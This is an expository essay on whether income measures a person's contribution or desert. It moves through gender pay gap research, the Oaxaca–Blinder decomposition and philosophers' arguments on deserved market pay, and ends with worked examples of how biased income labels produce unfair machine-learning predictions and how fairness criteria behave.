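*A Second Look at the Process of Occupational Feminization and Pay Reduction* (2018), which used later data, found that the link between an occupation's share of women and its pay had weakened and was no longer statistically significant by 2015. After controlling for education, however, the link had grown stronger over time. Women had been moving into occupations that require more education, and the financial return to education had been growing. Together, these changes hid a decline in pay relative to qualifications.

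If the devaluation account is correct, income misstates contribution, because pay falls while the work stays the same. Kristine Bartlett's union made essentially this argument about care work in New Zealand. If the queuing account is correct, women who could have done better-paid work are doing something else, so their contribution is unequal too. Some economists offer a third account, in which women with children accept lower wages in exchange for flexible hours or childcare at work. In that case, income leaves out part of what the job gives the worker, and low pay does not by itself show that the employer undervalues the work.

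Economists who measure a worker's contribution by the revenue it brings in may not detect unequal pay. If customers or governments also pay less for work that women usually do, the employer's revenue from that work falls along with the wages. The wage could then equal the worker's measured contribution. Anyone who thinks that care workers contribute more than they earn needs a measure of the value of care other than its price.

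### Parenthood and unpaid care

Parents who look after their own children receive no income for a service that other families pay for. Suppose two parents each earn $28 an hour. One works 40 hours a week and makes about $58,200 a year. The other works 24 hours, makes about $34,900 and spends 16 hours a week looking after the children. If a carer would charge $20 an hour, that care is worth about $16,600 a year. Including it would bring the part-time parent's total to about $51,600, and a label for income above $50,000 would change from no to yes.

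This parent's income therefore greatly understates her contribution if output includes unpaid care. If only what people sell counts as output, she does contribute less by working part-time, and the remaining issue is whether the couple divided the work freely or whether her employer, the price of childcare or other people's expectations left little choice.

The official weekly figures are consistent with a large effect of parenthood. Among people aged 25 to 34 who work full time, women earn about 90% as much as men. The ratio falls to 82% at ages 35 to 44, 79% at 45 to 54 and 76% at 55 to 64. But a single year's figures compare different generations, and the older women started work when employers treated women worse, so the fall can't be attributed to parenthood alone.

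Time away from work continues to affect pay after a parent returns. In *The Gender Wage Gap*, a review of the American evidence with new estimates, Blau and Kahn (2016) conclude that career interruptions and shorter hours still lower women's pay significantly in highly skilled occupations. A possible reason is that these jobs pay a premium for long or continuous hours. If someone who works 50 hours a week is more valuable per hour than someone who works 30, pay reflects contribution, and the inequality comes from who is free to work 50 hours. If employers instead pay mothers less because they assume mothers are less committed, pay understates mothers' contribution.

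### Schooling and inherited wealth

Among full-time workers aged 25 and over, the median weekly wage is $819 (about $42,600 a year) for people who did not finish high school, $993 (about $51,600) for those who finished but did not go to college, and $1,752 (about $91,100) for those with at least a bachelor's degree. So a child who leaves a poor school without a diploma will probably fall below the cutoff of an income label set at $50,000.

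The low wage of someone who lacked access to education may be a fair measure of what that person adds to output, since people who never had the chance to learn accounting can't do much accounting. The injustice came earlier, when unequal access to education made people's contributions unequal. The wage misstates contribution only to the extent that employers pay for a degree rather than for what its holder can do. Graduates then earn more than they add, and capable people without degrees earn less than they add.

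Inherited wealth works partly in the same way. It can pay for a good school or support someone through months of unpaid training, and so raise what they later contribute. It also produces income directly through investment returns, which the Census Bureau counts in household income. Suppose two colleagues each earn $38,000 for the same work, and one also receives $14,000 a year in dividends from shares left by a grandparent. The heir has an income of $52,000 and would count as a high earner, but both contribute the same amount through their work, so income overstates the heir's contribution.

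### Dividing a pay gap into explained and unexplained parts

Economists often want to know how much of a pay difference comes from measured characteristics such as experience. The standard method is the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder introduced separately in 1973. It begins by fitting one equation to men's wages and another to women's. With a single characteristic x, such as years of experience, the equations are

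men: w = a_m + b_m × x

women: w = a_f + b_f × x

Here b is what an extra year of experience adds to the wage, and a is the predicted wage of someone with no experience. A fitted equation of this kind always passes through the averages, so men's average wage is a_m + b_m × x̄_m, where x̄_m is men's average experience, and women's is a_f + b_f × x̄_f. Subtracting one from the other, then adding and subtracting b_m × x̄_f, gives

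w̄_m − w̄_f = b_m × (x̄_m − x̄_f) + [(a_m − a_f) + x̄_f × (b_m − b_f)].

The term before the square brackets is the explained part. It is how much less women would earn than men on average if the men's equation applied to both and only their experience differed. The term in brackets is the unexplained pay gap, which comes from the difference between the two equations.

Suppose men start at $14 an hour and gain 60 cents for each year of experience, while women start at $12 and gain 50 cents. Men average 20 years of experience and women 15. Men's average wage is then 14 + 0.60 × 20 = $26.00, and women's is 12 + 0.50 × 15 = $19.50, a gap of $6.50. The part explained by experience is 0.60 × 5 = $3.00. The unexplained part is (14 − 12) + 15 × (0.60 − 0.50) = $3.50, or 54% of the gap.

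The split depends on whether the men's or the women's pay equation serves as the standard. If each year of experience counts for the 50 cents that women receive, the explained part drops to $2.50 and the unexplained part rises to $4.00, or 62% of the gap. Neither choice is wrong, so the same labour market can have different unexplained shares.

Blau and Kahn applied this kind of analysis to a long-running survey of American families that records actual work experience. They studied full-time employees aged 25 to 64 who had worked at least 26 weeks in the year. They used the logarithm of hourly wages, which expresses pay differences as proportions. Women's average hourly pay in their two data sources rose from 62–64% of men's in 1980 to 79–82% in 2010.

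They decomposed the gap with two sets of controls. The smaller set covers education, experience, race, region and whether a person lives in a city. In 2010 these controls raised the ratio in the family survey only from about 79% to about 82%. By then women had more schooling than men on average, and the difference in full-time experience had shrunk from nearly seven years to 1.4. The larger set, which adds occupation, industry and union coverage, raised the ratio to about 92%. Occupation accounted for about a third of the gap and industry for somewhat under a fifth, while about 38% remained unexplained.

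The remaining 8% gap can change the label of someone near the $50,000 threshold. A man with an income of $54,000 is labeled as above it, while a woman with the same measured characteristics who earns 92% as much makes $49,680 and is labeled as below it. The gap has also closed most slowly among high earners. In the family survey, women's pay relative to men's in 2010 was eight or nine percentage points lower near the top than in the middle or at the bottom, so a label that picks out high earners depends on the part of the pay distribution where women are furthest behind.

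### What the unexplained gap leaves out and what it includes

The unexplained gap, which many people treat as a measure of discrimination, can overstate it because the gap includes the effect of every relevant characteristic that the data omit. In the example with $26.00 and $19.50, suppose that men work more night shifts and earn on average $1 an hour extra for doing so. If the data don't record shifts, the unexplained gap includes that dollar and overstates discrimination by $1. Psychological traits, such as willingness to take risks, may have a similar effect. Blau and Kahn judge that such traits account for a small to moderate portion of the gap.

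The unexplained gap can also understate discrimination, because discrimination may have produced the characteristics the analyst controls for. Suppose women in the example have five fewer years of experience because employers were slower to hire them. The analysis would still count the $3.00 as explained. In an extreme case, a firm might never promote women but pay all its managers equally and all its clerks equally. Controlling for occupation would then make the unexplained gap disappear.

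Wage data cover only people with jobs. Fewer women than men are employed, and the women missing from the data may have received low offers or stayed out of work for other reasons. Their absence can make the estimated pay gap too large or too small.

Those who think discrimination plays a limited part today point out that measured differences account for about 62% of the pay gap in Blau and Kahn's larger analysis. Men and women with similar experience in similar occupations and industries earn fairly similar hourly wages, so they attribute most of the gap to the work people do rather than to how employers treat them. The annual gap also partly reflects differences in hours. Kline and colleagues found that men and women were equally likely to hear back from employers, which gives this view some support, at least for entry-level jobs at large companies.

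Occupation, experience and hours can themselves result from unequal treatment, which is why Blau and Kahn report results with and without occupation. Working as a manager may show that a person has more skill, or only that an employer was willing to promote them. Blau and Kahn add that women who expect poor treatment in a field may never try to enter it. Equitable Growth's *Factsheet* on occupational segregation cites work by Darrick Hamilton, Algernon Austin and William Darity, who found that Black men were underrepresented in well-paid occupations even after accounting for education.

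The hiring experiment also supports this reply, even though men and women fared equally on average. Kline and colleagues found that clothing shops tended to favour women, while wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men. Discrimination that cancels out on average can still steer men and women into different industries. If those industries pay differently, an analyst who controls for industry will classify the resulting pay gap as explained.

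The share of the occupational difference that comes from unequal treatment is still unsettled, and no choice of controls can settle it. Discrimination could account for less than the 8% difference that remains after all the controls, because unmeasured characteristics may explain part of that remainder. It could also account for more than the 21% raw difference, because women in the survey had more schooling than men and might have earned more than men under equal treatment.

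The right controls depend on the purpose. To check whether a firm pays its engineers equally, an analyst should compare engineers with engineers. But if income is meant to measure what people could contribute, controlling for occupation would hide the problem, because it would compare an engineer working as a supermarket cashier only with other cashiers.

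## Whether income can show what a person deserves

Suppose that every employer paid each worker exactly the value the worker adds. Income from work would then be an accurate label for contribution. But people who treat income as a sign of merit usually want to know something else, which is what a person deserves. The best-known argument for equating the two has three steps:

1. In a competitive market, people earn the value they add.
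2. People deserve the value they add.
3. Therefore, people deserve what they earn in a competitive market.

Monopsony and discrimination count against the claim that pay matches contribution in real labour markets. *Just Deserts?*, an essay on American earnings inequality, disputes the claim because workers and employers differ in bargaining power. Even where pay does match contribution, the claim that people deserve to be paid according to their contribution is a moral one, which wage data can't confirm.

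### The case for deserved market income

In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), the American economist John Bates Clark made the classic argument that free competition tends to give workers what their labour creates and owners of capital what their capital creates. Imagine a bakery where one baker adds $400 a day in revenue, a second adds another $300 and a third another $200, although all three are equally skilled. If the going wage is $200 a day, the bakery hires all three and pays each $200, which is also the revenue it would lose if any one of them left. In that sense, each baker earns the value he or she adds.

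Clark thought a great deal depended on this result. If employers regularly robbed workers of what they produced, he wrote, "every right-minded man should become a socialist". His theory couldn't explain why one man had $500 a year and another $50,000, but he believed it could settle whether each income rightfully belonged to the man who received it. The historians Fiorito and Vatiero point to this ethical claim as a distinctive part of his work. Yet Clark left to "pure ethics" the question of whether it is just, in the highest sense, to give people what they produce, and noted that some socialists would pay people according to need.

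In *Spreading the Wealth Around* (2010), the Harvard economist N. Gregory Mankiw proposes a "Just Deserts Theory", under which a person who contributes more to society deserves a higher income that reflects that contribution. He first draws on public opinion, observing that few people resent the fortunes of J. K. Rowling or Steven Spielberg, but many resent a chief executive who fills the board with cronies or a banker whose firm survived only through a government bailout. He infers that people object to incomes that exceed contributions rather than to high incomes as such.

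Mankiw's other argument assumes that people begin with some time and talent, trade freely, and may break away with anyone who wants to join them. An allocation is in the core if no group could do better by leaving. Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that as the number of traders grows, the core shrinks until only the outcomes of a competitive market remain. Mankiw concludes that under any other allocation, some group would leave because its members were not getting their just deserts.

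The theorem concerns what a group could secure by leaving with the talents and goods it already has. A surgeon could secure a great deal, while someone too ill to work could secure almost nothing, so the core measures bargaining strength. It measures desert only if people deserve what they start with, and critics of the argument deny that they do.

Mankiw accepts that a market can pay people more or less than they contribute. Someone who earns money by polluting a river gets more than he contributed, so Mankiw would tax the pollution. He would also subsidise scientists whose basic research benefits people who never pay for it. So even on his theory, an income label would need correcting for harms and benefits to third parties before it could show what a person deserves.

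### Luck, talent and demand

Frank Knight, a Chicago economist who wanted a strong defence of free enterprise, thought Clark's argument was a bad one. In *Abstract Economics as Absolute Ethics*, Knight (1966) was answering the writer Henry Hazlitt, who had relied on Clark to show that capitalism is just. Knight replied that what people can produce depends on their ability and property and to a large extent on luck, and that it owes much more to "biological and social inheritance" than to their past efforts. By Clark's reasoning, an heir's dividends are the product of the heir's capital and so belong to the heir. Knight objected that the heir did nothing to create the capital.

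The bakers can be unlucky too. Suppose a fourth equally skilled baker moves to town, takes a job at the bakery and adds only $150 a day. The competitive wage falls to $150. The other three bake as well as before, but the bakery would now lose only $150 a day if one of them left. If people deserve the value they add, all three now deserve a quarter less because another baker joined the bakery.

Contribution also depends on what buyers want. Knight (1923) argued that satisfying wants cannot be the final test of value, because people also judge and argue about the wants themselves. The designer of an addictive betting app may add far more revenue than a care worker, but that revenue reflects how much gamblers spend, not whether the app is good for them.

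Friedrich Hayek accepted that market value is not merit and defended market pay anyway. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he pointed out that a fine voice has the same value to an audience however little credit the singer deserves for having it. To pay people by merit, some authority would have to judge how hard each person had tried and how well they had used their chances. Hayek thought a society run this way would be the opposite of a free one, so he wanted pay to follow the value of the service. This may be a good reason to keep markets, but it doesn't support using income as a label for merit.

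Robert Solow made a similar point about talent in a reply to a later article by Mankiw. He wrote that people may be born "gorgeous or smart or tall", and that these traits raise the market value of what they produce but not what they deserve (quoted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*). Height, for example, could affect an income label. Mankiw cites research in which each extra inch is associated with one to two percent more pay. At 1.5% an inch, if one man earns $49,000, a colleague four inches taller would earn about $52,000, and only the taller man would be above a $50,000 threshold.

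Mankiw had used height to argue against utilitarian taxation. He and Matthew Weinzierl calculated that a government trying to maximise total well-being should tax a tall man earning $50,000 about $4,500 more than a short man with the same income. Most people recoil from the idea or laugh at it. Mankiw takes this reaction as a sign that people's moral intuitions are not basically utilitarian, and he offers desert as an alternative.

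But people can reject a height tax without believing that tall men deserve to earn more. In *Defending the One Percent?*, the philosopher Peter Baumann (2014) distinguishes between telling someone "You should not have this" and saying that a particular fact is no reason for him to have it. A tall man may be entitled to his salary because his employer freely agreed to pay it, even if he did nothing to deserve the part that comes from his height. Robert Nozick, whom Mankiw cites as an ally, defended market incomes on roughly these grounds. Baumann notes that Nozick's theory concerns entitlement rather than desert, and that entitlement depends on how people acquired what they hold.

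John Rawls took the argument about talent furthest, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In Baumann's version of the objection, a person deserves a reward for an act only if he also deserves the abilities and resources that made the act possible, and usually he doesn't deserve those. Rawls still thought that people are entitled to the rewards a fair system has promised for what they did.

Nozick replied that the things that make a person deserving need not themselves be deserved. This seems right. The fastest runner can deserve the medal without having earned the lungs they were born with, and if everything behind an achievement had to be earned, nobody could deserve anything, even for hard work. But the reply shows only that unearned talent doesn't rule out desert, not that people deserve the amount the market pays them.

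Even if someone could measure how significant each person's contribution is, they would still need a rule for turning significance into money. Baumann calls this the problem of the missing desert function. American registered nurses earned $66,530 on average in 2009, while the average income in the top one percent was $1,219,700. If both groups got what they deserved, a typical member of the top one percent contributed about 18 times as much as a nurse. A defender of market pay can answer that prices are the missing rule, because they reflect what other people will give up for a service. But then "contribution" just means market value, and the claim that people deserve the value they add becomes the claim that they deserve their market income, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

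### Merit and the aims of a society

Amartya Sen's essay *Merit and Justice* (2000) questions whether merit can be identified before people have decided what they want their society to achieve. In Sen's account, people call an action meritorious because of the good it does, so their judgments of merit depend on their view of a good society. If they care about reducing inequality, an action's effect on inequality is part of its merit.

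Suppose a health service wants to reward its best doctors. The best may be a fast surgeon in a large city if the service aims to perform as many operations as possible, or a general practitioner who moved to a remote valley if it wants everyone to live within reach of care. Even complete and accurate records of both doctors' work would not show which of them has more merit. Sen also separates rewards that encourage useful actions from rewards that people deserve. A hospital may need to pay a bonus for night shifts to staff a ward, whether or not the people who take those shifts are more deserving than those who work days.

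Baumann raises a related difficulty about managers who launch a product that both creates jobs and damages the environment. Their contribution depends on how much weight each effect should get. Mankiw's tax on pollution would subtract the damage from their income, but someone would first have to decide how bad the damage is.

Knight still thought that rewarding productivity "surely has some ethical validity", partly because people need a reason to produce. He wanted societies to weigh it against need, the unpleasantness of different jobs and the harm done by extreme inequality, but he saw no formula for the right compromise. Since nobody could define justice as such, he suggested dealing with specific injustices that people can agree on. This advice is useful for choosing a label, because it is easier to agree that an employer underpaid a woman who did the same job as a man than to agree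 on what everyone's work deserves.

### A conflict between two kinds of fair pay

Agreement on what people deserve would not be enough to make pay a reliable label. Suppose that everyone accepts that people deserve to be paid for the labour they put in. Peng, Naecker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical*, consider crowdworkers, who do small online tasks such as labeling the data that machine-learning models learn from. Two natural complaints about their pay are "I get less than someone who does the same work" and "I do more work than someone who gets the same pay". To rule out both complaints between groups, two conditions have to hold:

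Group ⊥ Pay | Labour

Group ⊥ Labour | Pay

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "among people with the same". Under the first condition, people who put in the same labour have the same chances of each level of pay, whichever group they belong to. Under the second, among people with the same pay, labour has the same average and spread in every group.

Peng and colleagues state that the two conditions cannot both hold if a firm sets pay by measured output, output is an imperfect guide to labour, and the groups differ in their labour or pay. They derive this from a known result about fairness criteria in machine learning, where the first condition corresponds to equal opportunity.

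In an invented example, two groups of 100 people each transcribe handwritten lines. In group A, 50 people work for the full hour and 50 for half of it. In group B, where more people have children to look after, 20 work for the full hour and 80 for half. The firm pays a bonus to anyone who transcribes enough lines. Because some handwriting is easier to read, 80% of the full-hour workers and 20% of the half-hour workers in each group get the bonus.

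| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Full-hour workers with a bonus | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Half-hour workers with a bonus | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Share of bonuses that go to full-hour workers | 80% | 50% |

The first condition holds, since a full-hour worker has an 80% chance of a bonus in either group. The second fails, because a worker who gets a bonus is much less likely to have worked the full hour in group B than in group A. In both groups, a bonus multiplies the odds that a person worked the full hour by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Those odds start at 1 to 1 in group A and 1 to 4 in group B, so they end at 4 to 1 in group A and 1 to 1 in group B. The final odds could match only if the starting odds were the same in both groups or if only full-hour workers got bonuses.

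The firm could set a higher bar for group B, so that only 12 full-hour and 3 half-hour workers in that group got a bonus. Full-hour workers would then receive 80% of the bonuses in both groups, but a full-hour worker's chance of getting one would be 60% in group B and 80% in group A. The same label still stands for different amounts of labour, even though nobody in the example discriminated when measuring output.

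Peng and colleagues take two suggestions from Richard Darlington, who studied a similar conflict in university admissions in 1971. The first is to measure more accurately, which brings both conditions closer to being met. The second is to ask people which trade-off they would accept where the conditions still conflict. The paper describes an experiment for this but reports no results. A thousand crowdworkers would transcribe text and then vote on how to share a bonus. Half would vote hypothetically, and half would know that the vote could decide their actual pay. The vote could show what workers are willing to accept, but it would be weaker evidence of what they deserve, since fast workers have an obvious reason to prefer payment by the line.

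### Labels from a fairer imagined world

The conflict disappears if the groups do not differ, and some researchers have proposed making predictions for an imagined world in which they don't. *What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2022) starts from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. People must then decide what makes two individuals equal for the task at hand, which attributes to protect, and how treatment should change with what Aristotle called a person's worthiness. A statistical model can help only after they have made these decisions, by estimating the parts of worthiness that nobody can observe.

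Bothmann and colleagues define a fictitious, normatively desired (FiND) world in which a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through factors such as education or place of residence. Suppose a woman has a 40% chance of earning more than $50,000 but would have a 60% chance if sex had no effect on income. The 60% is then the basis for treating her fairly. Her outcome in the FiND world is the construct Y*, and the construct gap for women like her averages −20 percentage points.

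Nobody can collect data from the FiND world, so Bothmann and colleagues approximate it by "warping" real data. Their method keeps each person's rank within their own group. In a simple version, a woman who earns more than 70% of women would receive the income of a man who earns more than 70% of men. The full method adjusts every feature that the protected attribute affects, one after another, so it requires a diagram of what causes what. The researchers have to supply much of that diagram themselves.

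The ranks are meant to preserve individual merit, but they also preserve other advantages. A woman may rank high among women because her parents paid for a good school. Family wealth is not usually a protected attribute, so she would keep that advantage in the warped data. For Rawls, wealth at birth is as undeserved as sex, so income in a world that corrects only for sex is still a poor measure of what a person deserves.

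Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, work out what the FiND world implies for groups. If sex has no effect on income, the same share of men and women must earn more than $50,000, which is far from true in the Adult data. Demographic parity, equal error rates and equal reliability of predictions no longer conflict when base rates are equal. Leininger and colleagues say one can justify equal base rates by presuming that the real-world differences come entirely from past discrimination and biased data collection. Anyone who thinks some of the difference comes from free choices about hours or occupation would reject that presumption. Another version of the FiND world lets some effects of a protected attribute remain, but it requires someone to choose which ones.

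In simulations and on American mortgage data, Leininger and colleagues found that training on adjusted data satisfied several fairness criteria at once without making predictions less accurate. They could compare the adjusted data with a fair world in the simulations because they had built that world themselves. They couldn't do this for the mortgages, where they measured accuracy against the adjusted outcomes. The method is a technical success, but these results can't show that the adjusted outcomes are the ones people deserved. Lenders also face a practical problem, because borrowers repay out of their actual incomes. If a lender approves loans by FiND-world risk, somebody has to cover the extra defaults. Bothmann and colleagues suggest that society as a whole may choose to bear such burdens.

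### One income, three sizes of gap

Blau and Kahn found that women in 2010 earned about 79% of what men earned before adjustment, and about 92% with their larger set of controls. For illustration, this example assumes that both figures are causal effects of sex and apply equally to every woman. The table shows what the income label of a woman who earns $45,000 a year ought to have been under three standards.

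| Standard for the income she should have had | That income | Construct gap | Above $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her market pay, if it matches what she adds | $45,000 | $0 | No |
| Her pay if sex had no effect except through her experience, occupation and other measured characteristics | $48,900 | −$3,900 | No |
| Her pay if sex had no effect at all | $57,000 | −$12,000 | Yes |

A follower of Rawls might reject all three rows, because unearned talent still determines a person's income in each. Others would reject money as the measure. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) describes "fairness" as a placeholder for several egalitarian ideals, whose supporters disagree about whether to equalise well-being, resources or people's ability to do the things that matter to them.

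Better data could improve the estimates of 79% and 92%, and could show whether her employer pays her the value she adds. But whoever chooses a row has to decide which influences on her income she should have to live with. Mankiw likewise accepts that "data alone cannot settle the matter" when he compares his own theory with utilitarianism.

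## How the gap becomes unfair predictions

Once contribution is defined, arithmetic can show how a model trained on income treats people whose income understates their contribution. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 400 of the men and 400 of the women are high contributors. An employer wants to find the high contributors but has only income records, so it trains a model to predict who has a high income.

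| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High contributors with a high income | 360 of 400 | 240 of 400 |
| Other people with a high income | 60 of 600 | 30 of 600 |
| Everyone with a high income | 420 of 1,000 | 270 of 1,000 |

The average of Y − Y* is +2 percentage points for men (42% have the label and 40% are high contributors) and −13 points for women.

Suppose the model predicts the label perfectly, and so selects 420 men and 270 women. It satisfies equal opportunity on the label because it selects every man and every woman with a high income. It also satisfies equalised odds, a stricter criterion that adds equal selection rates for men and women with negative labels. Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, note that a perfect predictor of the label always satisfies equalised odds. Yet the model selects 90% of the high-contributing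 men and only 60% of the high-contributing women, missing 40 of these men and 160 of these women.

Reviewing the people selected would barely reveal the problem. High contributors make up 360 of the 420 selected men (86%) and 240 of the 270 selected women (89%), so an employer who reviewed its recruits a year later would see a difference of only three points. But a high-contributing woman's chance of selection is thirty points lower than a high-contributing man's, and the review would leave out the 160 high-contributing women who were not selected. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue from cases in health care that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others.

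### What the model learns

The same thing happens with any label and any features. A model trained with squared error learns E[Y | X], the average label among people with features X. Since Y = Y* + (Y − Y*), that average is the average of the construct plus the average of the gap. People with the same features can belong to different groups, so the average gap among them is a weighted average of the groups' gaps:

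E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + Σₐ P(a | X) × E[Y − Y* | X, a].

The sum runs over the groups a. P(a | X) is the share of people with features X who belong to group a, and E[Y − Y* | X, a] is the average gap among those members.

E[Y* | X] is the prediction the employer wanted, and the sum is the error. More data will not shrink this error, because it is part of the quantity the model is estimating. A gap that is the same for everyone leaves the ranking correct, but if the gap differs between groups, the error in a person's prediction depends on how strongly their features indicate a group.

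### Why deleting the sex column fails

The employer now has a work sample that shows exactly who is a high contributor, and 400 jobs to fill with the highest-scoring applicants. The model no longer predicts income perfectly, but its inputs are enough to rank people by contribution. For high contributors, Y* is 1, and the average gap is −0.1 for men and −0.4 for women.

When sex is an input, P(a | X) is 0 or 1. High-contributing men score 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and high-contributing women score 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so all 400 jobs go to men. If the employer deletes the sex column, and nothing else in the data is related to sex, every high contributor scores 1 − (0.5 × 0.1) − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.75. Drawing lots among them would give about 200 jobs to each sex, so deleting the column works in this case.

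It stops working when another feature reveals sex. Suppose the data also record whether applicants visit a certain website, and 90% of the men and 10% of the women visit it, regardless of their contribution. High contributors who visit the site are 90% men, so they score 1 − (0.9 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.87. High contributors who don't visit it are 90% women, so they score 0.63.

| Inputs besides the work sample | Score of high contributors | Who gets the 400 jobs |
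|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men 0.90, women 0.60 | 400 men |
| Nothing related to sex | 0.75 | About 200 men and 200 women |
| The website | Visitors 0.87, others 0.63 | 360 men and 40 women |

The model was trained to predict income, and the website helps it do that, even though the website has nothing to do with how much anyone contributes.

Deleting the column also removes useful information. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) model a planner who wants fairer outcomes and knows that the measured outcome may differ from the outcome of interest in ways related to group membership. They find that the planner would still give the algorithm every characteristic, including group membership, and would address fairness later, when deciding whom to select. In the example, an employer who knew the gaps could treat a man's 0.9 and a woman's 0.6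 as equivalent. But beliefs about the gap would have to come from somewhere other than the labels, and Rambachan and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees on what the outcome of interest is.

### Experiments with altered labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested how much the other features matter. In seven datasets, they kept the protected attribute out of the inputs and changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, but not in the test data. They then measured the difference between the two groups in how often the model selected people whose test label was positive.

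They also trained a separate model to guess group membership from the remaining features. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset and protected attribute | How well other features reveal the group | Difference with no labels changed | With 20% changed | With all changed |
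|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 1 point | 9 | 48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Crime rates of communities, race | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| German Credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment (folktables), race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

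The four datasets whose features best reveal the group had the largest differences. For COMPAS and the employment data, even changing every positive label had no statistically significant effect. The formula predicts this pattern. When features reveal little about group membership, the model can't lower its predictions for one group alone, and in the employment data the advantaged group's selection rate fell too. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But Ceccon and colleagues also removed the most revealing features from Adult one at a time, and the altered labels did less harm as more features were removed.

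They compared this with removing the disadvantaged group from the training data entirely. That changed the difference very little in most datasets, although for sex in Adult it rose from 8 points to 21. They also suggest that when a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of training. The evidence for that is weaker, because the difference was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons, but most of these improvements were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

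The experiments measure the harm from errors that the researchers added. The unaltered Adult labels in the test data already contain any gap between income and merit, which the experiments could not detect.

### Equal selection rates don't find the missing women

Since the employer can't rely on the label, it might require demographic parity and select 420 women as well as 420 men. The extra 150 women have to come from the 730 with low incomes, of whom 160 are high contributors. The earlier model, which predicts income perfectly, has no other information about contribution, so it can only choose among these women at random. It would find about 33 of the 160 high contributors and miss the other 127.

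The counts are now equal, but the model selects 68% of the high-contributing women and 90% of the high-contributing men. Among the selected women, the share of high contributors has fallen from 89% to 65%. A manager who compared the recruits might well conclude that women are less able, but the share fell because the employer could not tell which women to add.

Demographic parity determines how many people to select from each group, but not which ones. Dunkelau and Duong point out that a system can satisfy it by predicting properly for one group and randomly for the other. To find the 160 women, the employer needs evidence about contribution that income doesn't provide.

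### Two worlds with the same data

So far we have assumed that 400 women in the example are high contributors. The employer would not know this. In a second possible world, everyone's features, sex and income are the same, but the high contributors are exactly the people with high incomes, 420 men and 270 women.

| | World with a gap | World without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Men with a high income | 420 | 420 |
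| Women with a high income | 270 | 270 |
| High-contributing men | 400 | 420 |
| High-contributing women | 400 | 270 |
| High-contributing men selected by a perfect model of income | 90% | 100% |
| High-contributing women selected by the same model | 60% | 100% |
| High contributors among 150 women added for parity | About 33 | 0 |

The employer can see only the first two rows, which are the same in both worlds. A model trained in either world would therefore be the same, and so would its accuracy and its score on every fairness test that uses the label, because all of these depend only on the features, groups, labels and predictions. But the model is badly unfair in one world, where demographic parity would help some overlooked women, and faultless in the other, where demographic parity would only add mistakes.

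No dataset of features, groups and labels can prove that a gap exists, because the data always fit the assumption that there is none, with Y* = Y for every person. The data also can't prove that there is no gap, because they fit the assumption that some of the negative labels are wrong. Ceccon and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own bias measures.

Outside information, such as a second measure of contribution, can help. Without it, an analyst can calculate how much a conclusion would change under gaps of different sizes, as *The Fragility of Fairness* does. The paper classifies 69% of the realistic benchmark datasets it examined as using a proxy label, so the problem is common.

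### Two opposed assumptions

People who have to act without outside evidence must assume something about the construct. Friedler and colleagues gave names to two common assumptions. "What you see is what you get" holds that the observed data reflect the construct accurately. "We're all equal" holds that groups do not differ in the construct. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, use exact versions for labels:

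What you see is what you get: Y* = Y.

We're all equal: Y* ⊥ A, so the construct is statistically independent of group membership.

In the example, "we're all equal" is true in the world with a gap, and "what you see is what you get" is true in the world without one. Both would be false if, say, 410 men and 330 women were high contributors.

"We're all equal" has two readings. An admissions office may believe that applicants from different groups are equally able and that a test understates the ability of some. Or it may accept that the groups differ today, attribute this to unfair causes such as the quality of neighbourhood schools, and decide to treat them as equal anyway. Friedler and colleagues treat the two readings alike because the mathematics is the same. But a study of the test could refute only the first, because the second is a decision about what to hold against applicants. A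 woman whom engineering firms refused to hire, and who now works at a till, fits the second reading much better than the first.

To work out which fairness test suits which assumption, Yeom and Tschantz define disparity amplification. For yes-or-no outcomes, a model amplifies disparity if the difference between the groups' selection rates is larger than the difference in the construct:

|Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)| > |Pr(Y* = 1 | A = 0) − Pr(Y* = 1 | A = 1)|.

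A model that predicts income perfectly selects 42% of men and 27% of women, a difference of 15 points. The model amplifies disparity in the world with a construct gap, where men and women do not differ on the construct, but not in the world without one, where they also differ on it by 15 points.

Yeom and Tschantz require a fairness test to rule out amplification and to allow a model that predicts the construct perfectly. Demographic parity meets both requirements if "we're all equal" is true, and equalised odds meets them if "what you see is what you get" is true.

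Equalised odds can permit amplification when the label is biased, as it did in the opening example. Demographic parity reduces accuracy when the groups really differ. If the true difference between them is d, a model that satisfies parity can have an accuracy of at most 1 − d/2, averaged over the two groups. In the world without a gap, d is 0.15 and the maximum is 92.5%. A model can reach this by classifying every man correctly and selecting 150 women who are not high contributors. Friedler and colleagues argue that in such a world, treating groups equally can itself discriminate against the group that performs better.

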